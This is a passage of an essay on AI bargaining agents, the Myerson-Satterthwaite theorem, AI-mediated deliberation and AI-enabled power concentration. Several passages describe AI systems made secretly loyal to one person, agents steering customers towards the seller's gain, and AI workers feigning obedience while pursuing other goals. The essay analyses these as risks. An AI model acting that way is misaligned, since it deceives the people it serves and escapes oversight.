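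They also distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A shop's own agent may know the stock better but steer buyers towards whatever earns the shop most. In Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals, so customers may not notice being steered either. Some of the control that Krier hopes to give individuals could end up with the companies that supply their agents.

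### Why good bargainers still miss good deals

Even perfectly loyal and intelligent agents would miss some worthwhile deals. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that, in general, no set of bargaining rules can secure every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value. The theorem assumes that either can walk away, that nobody subsidises the deal, and that the ranges of their possible values overlap.

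Suppose a drummer has the right to practise at night, and his neighbour wants to pay him to be quiet. The right is worth between £0 and £100 to him, and quiet is worth between £0 and £100 to her, with every value equally likely. Each names a price. If hers is at least as high as his, they trade halfway between the two prices.

If both were honest, they would make every worthwhile deal. But a drummer who would accept £40 can expect to do better by asking for more, and his neighbour by offering less than silence is worth to her. When each is responding as well as possible to the other, he asks for two thirds of his value plus £25, and she offers two thirds of hers plus £8.33. A drummer with a value of £40 therefore asks for £51.67:

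| What silence is worth to her | Her offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £41.67 | No deal, and they lose a gain of £10 |
| £60 | £48.33 | No deal, and they lose a gain of £20 |
| £70 | £55.00 | A deal at £53.33, with a total gain of £30 |

They trade only if silence is worth at least £25 more to her than practising is to him. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would do better on average here. If we measure the values from 0 to 1 and call the gap between them *d*, positive gaps have density 1 − *d*, so the average gain from making every worthwhile deal is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Trading only when the gap is at least 1/4 gives 9/64, or about 84 per cent of that. The pair misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

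An outsider could get both to be honest by charging the neighbour what the drummer says his right is worth, and paying the drummer what the neighbour says silence is worth. Neither could gain by lying, because their own figure would affect only whether they traded, not the price they got. But the outsider would have to cover the difference between the two amounts each time they traded. This would cost 1/6 on average, as much as the deals themselves are worth on average.

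More intelligence wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly, but better information might. If the drummer's agent could work out from the neighbour's past behaviour the most she would pay, the deal would go through, but the drummer could take the whole gain. A neutral AI could treat them more fairly if both told it the truth, but each would have a reason to mislead it.

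Other cases can be better or worse. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible rules always secure at least half of the potential gain, but in some cases barely more. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that two people can sometimes trade with full efficiency if they dislike risk enough or their wealth affects their choices enough. Competition also helps, because a truck with a choice of five streets doesn't have to accept one street's price.

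Krier can accept all this, because hardly any of these deals happen today and securing even half of the gains would be a big improvement. The problem is more serious when a deal needs many people's consent. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everyone affected can block a deal, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when the deal is clearly worthwhile.

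Bargains can fail even when nobody is hiding information. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms couldn't agree to limit automation even if negotiating were free. Suppose each of ten firms could save £2 million by replacing its workers, but those workers would then spend less, which would reduce every firm's profit by £0.5 million, including their former employer's. A firm that automates alone gains £1.5 million, but if all ten do it, each loses £3 million. All ten would do better if they agreed not to automate, but if nine agree, the tenth gains by refusing to join and automating. The nine could threaten to scrap the agreement unless the tenth joins, but it has little reason to believe them, because keeping the agreement limits their losses to £0.5 million each.

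### What people bring to the table

Bargains also reflect what each side starts with. Suppose two families live on different streets, and truck fumes would disturb their sleep equally. The richer family might want £50 a night to put up with the fumes, while the poorer one needs money and would accept £5. The trucks will use the poorer family's street.

It also matters who starts with the right. If the drummer has a right to make noise, his neighbour must pay him for silence, and if she has a right to silence, he must pay her to practise. Coase's argument suggests that they should end up with about the same amount of drumming either way. But McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem to such disputes and found that, in the cases they studied, even the most efficient rules favour the status quo, so the starting right affects how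 much noise there is as well as who pays.

Krier accepts that who starts with which rights is a political choice, and he would leave it to courts and elected governments. He would give everyone a basic AI agent at public expense, and settle questions such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of money. He also wants the state to enforce contracts and to forbid things nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to start a pandemic.

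This leaves the state with a lot of power. A government can promise not to seize what people gain from their bargains, but no higher court can make it keep the promise. Krier hopes that public records of every deal would make seizures politically damaging. That might work where voters can punish a government. But gradual disempowerment could weaken voters, and it would also leave people with less to offer in a bargain.

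If Krier's system worked, ordinary people would gain short-term control over many small things, such as tonight's noise or next year's building. They wouldn't control the combined effect of all the bargains, any more than shoppers now control the combined effect of all their purchases. Competition from other countries could also undo some of the gains, because a factory that had to buy the consent of 10,000 residents might move to a country where residents had no right to refuse.

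### Helping a group decide what it wants

Voting on starting rights requires people to decide together what they want, and AI has helped small groups do this. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing an AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a group wrote their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a statement it predicted they would support. They criticised the draft, and the system revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

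That is a modest advantage, but the system could run thousands of discussions at once, which no human mediator could. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), groups were also less divided afterwards. The system weighted majority and minority views fairly at first, but gave minority views too much weight after incorporating the criticisms.

People still have to read and write, so their attention limits how much they can discuss. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that would deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but people might lose one of the main benefits of deliberation, because they may never hear the arguments that would have changed their minds.

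Another approach keeps people in the discussion and uses AI to prepare them for it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment that 1,173 people completed in groups of three, each with at least one supporter and one opponent of a policy. Before the discussion, some watched an irrelevant video, some reflected without help, and others reflected with an AI. If they asked the AI for facts, it told them to look the facts up themselves. This precaution is sensible because an AI that informed millions of people could shape what they wanted.

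None of these groups had the power to carry out what they agreed on. A citizens' panel may reach a consensus on housing that the government then ignores.

### When a few people no longer need the rest

A small group might gain much wider control without persuading anyone. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Large projects have always depended on people who could refuse to take part, like the corporals in Tolstoy's account of Napoleon's war. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, argues that AI could remove this limit for whoever has the best systems. She describes three pathways:

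- **Power grabs.** A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company's chief executive could make its systems secretly loyal to her, and each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next. Someone could also hack many military systems at once.
- **Economic forces.** A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to serve its voters. One company or country might also outgrow everyone else. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent after about 25 years.
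- **Epistemic interference.** People may fail to understand what is happening in time to stop it, because companies keep secrets, events move too quickly, or AI advisers favour the firms that made them.

Hadshar is most worried about combinations of these risks. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier, and confused voters are less likely to resist. In *New 80k problem profile* she calls her account an interim overview and says that experts disagree. Some fear a single ruler, others fear a few thousand people with unchecked power, and some think power could become this concentrated without anyone planning it.

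The winners would control much more than Krier's bargainers would, including which AI systems exist, how people use them and who benefits. But they might not get everything they wanted, as the Soviet government found with its grain. If other people kept their own AIs, the economy might also become too complex to direct.

A ruler with millions of AI workers would also depend on their obedience, and he couldn't check everything they did. If they were pursuing some other goal and only happened to agree with him for now, they would already be in control.

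### Would rivals undo it?

Past dictatorships haven't lasted forever, partly because they had rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outperformed the Soviet Union. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave two reasons why AI might change this. A single power that dominated the whole world would have no rivals. And if several powers remained, AI might let them make a permanent deal to divide the world, with AI systems enforcing it. She isn't sure such enforcement will be technically possible.

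An AI government could also keep following a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. These arguments are strongest once someone has won control. Until then, other governments and companies have good reasons to resist, and today's most powerful people have a lot to lose. Hadshar also accepts that AI may not give any one developer a large and lasting lead.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that "no one entity should be in charge", whether it is a government, a careful company or an AI with good values. He rejects the idea of a single winner, which some people might welcome because a company without competitors could take more time over safety, and a world with one power would have no wars between great powers. He thinks the United States has done well for 250 years because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its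 presidents. He also points out that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies in the 1950s, to justify taking away freedoms, and that people later judged the loss of freedom too great.

Barak's case against a benevolent ruler is convincing, since goodwill can run out. But spreading power out doesn't by itself give anyone control. A hundred equally strong companies could still push one another into automating faster than any of them would like. They would also need a way to make and enforce agreements, as governments had for CFCs.

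It is hard to build such checks without helping someone else to gain power. Auditors who check AI systems for secret loyalties make it harder for a company to seize control of a government. But according to Hadshar, they could also stop a well-meaning company from giving itself a way to switch off its systems if a government misused them. Government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company's coup but help an official to stage one. Even tools that help citizens organise could help people plot a coup.

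Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition will learn to steer history before any single group can seize control. They think this probably isn't feasible today but may become feasible in time. The coalition's chances depend partly on whether AI helps people reach agreements before it lets one group act without anyone else's agreement.
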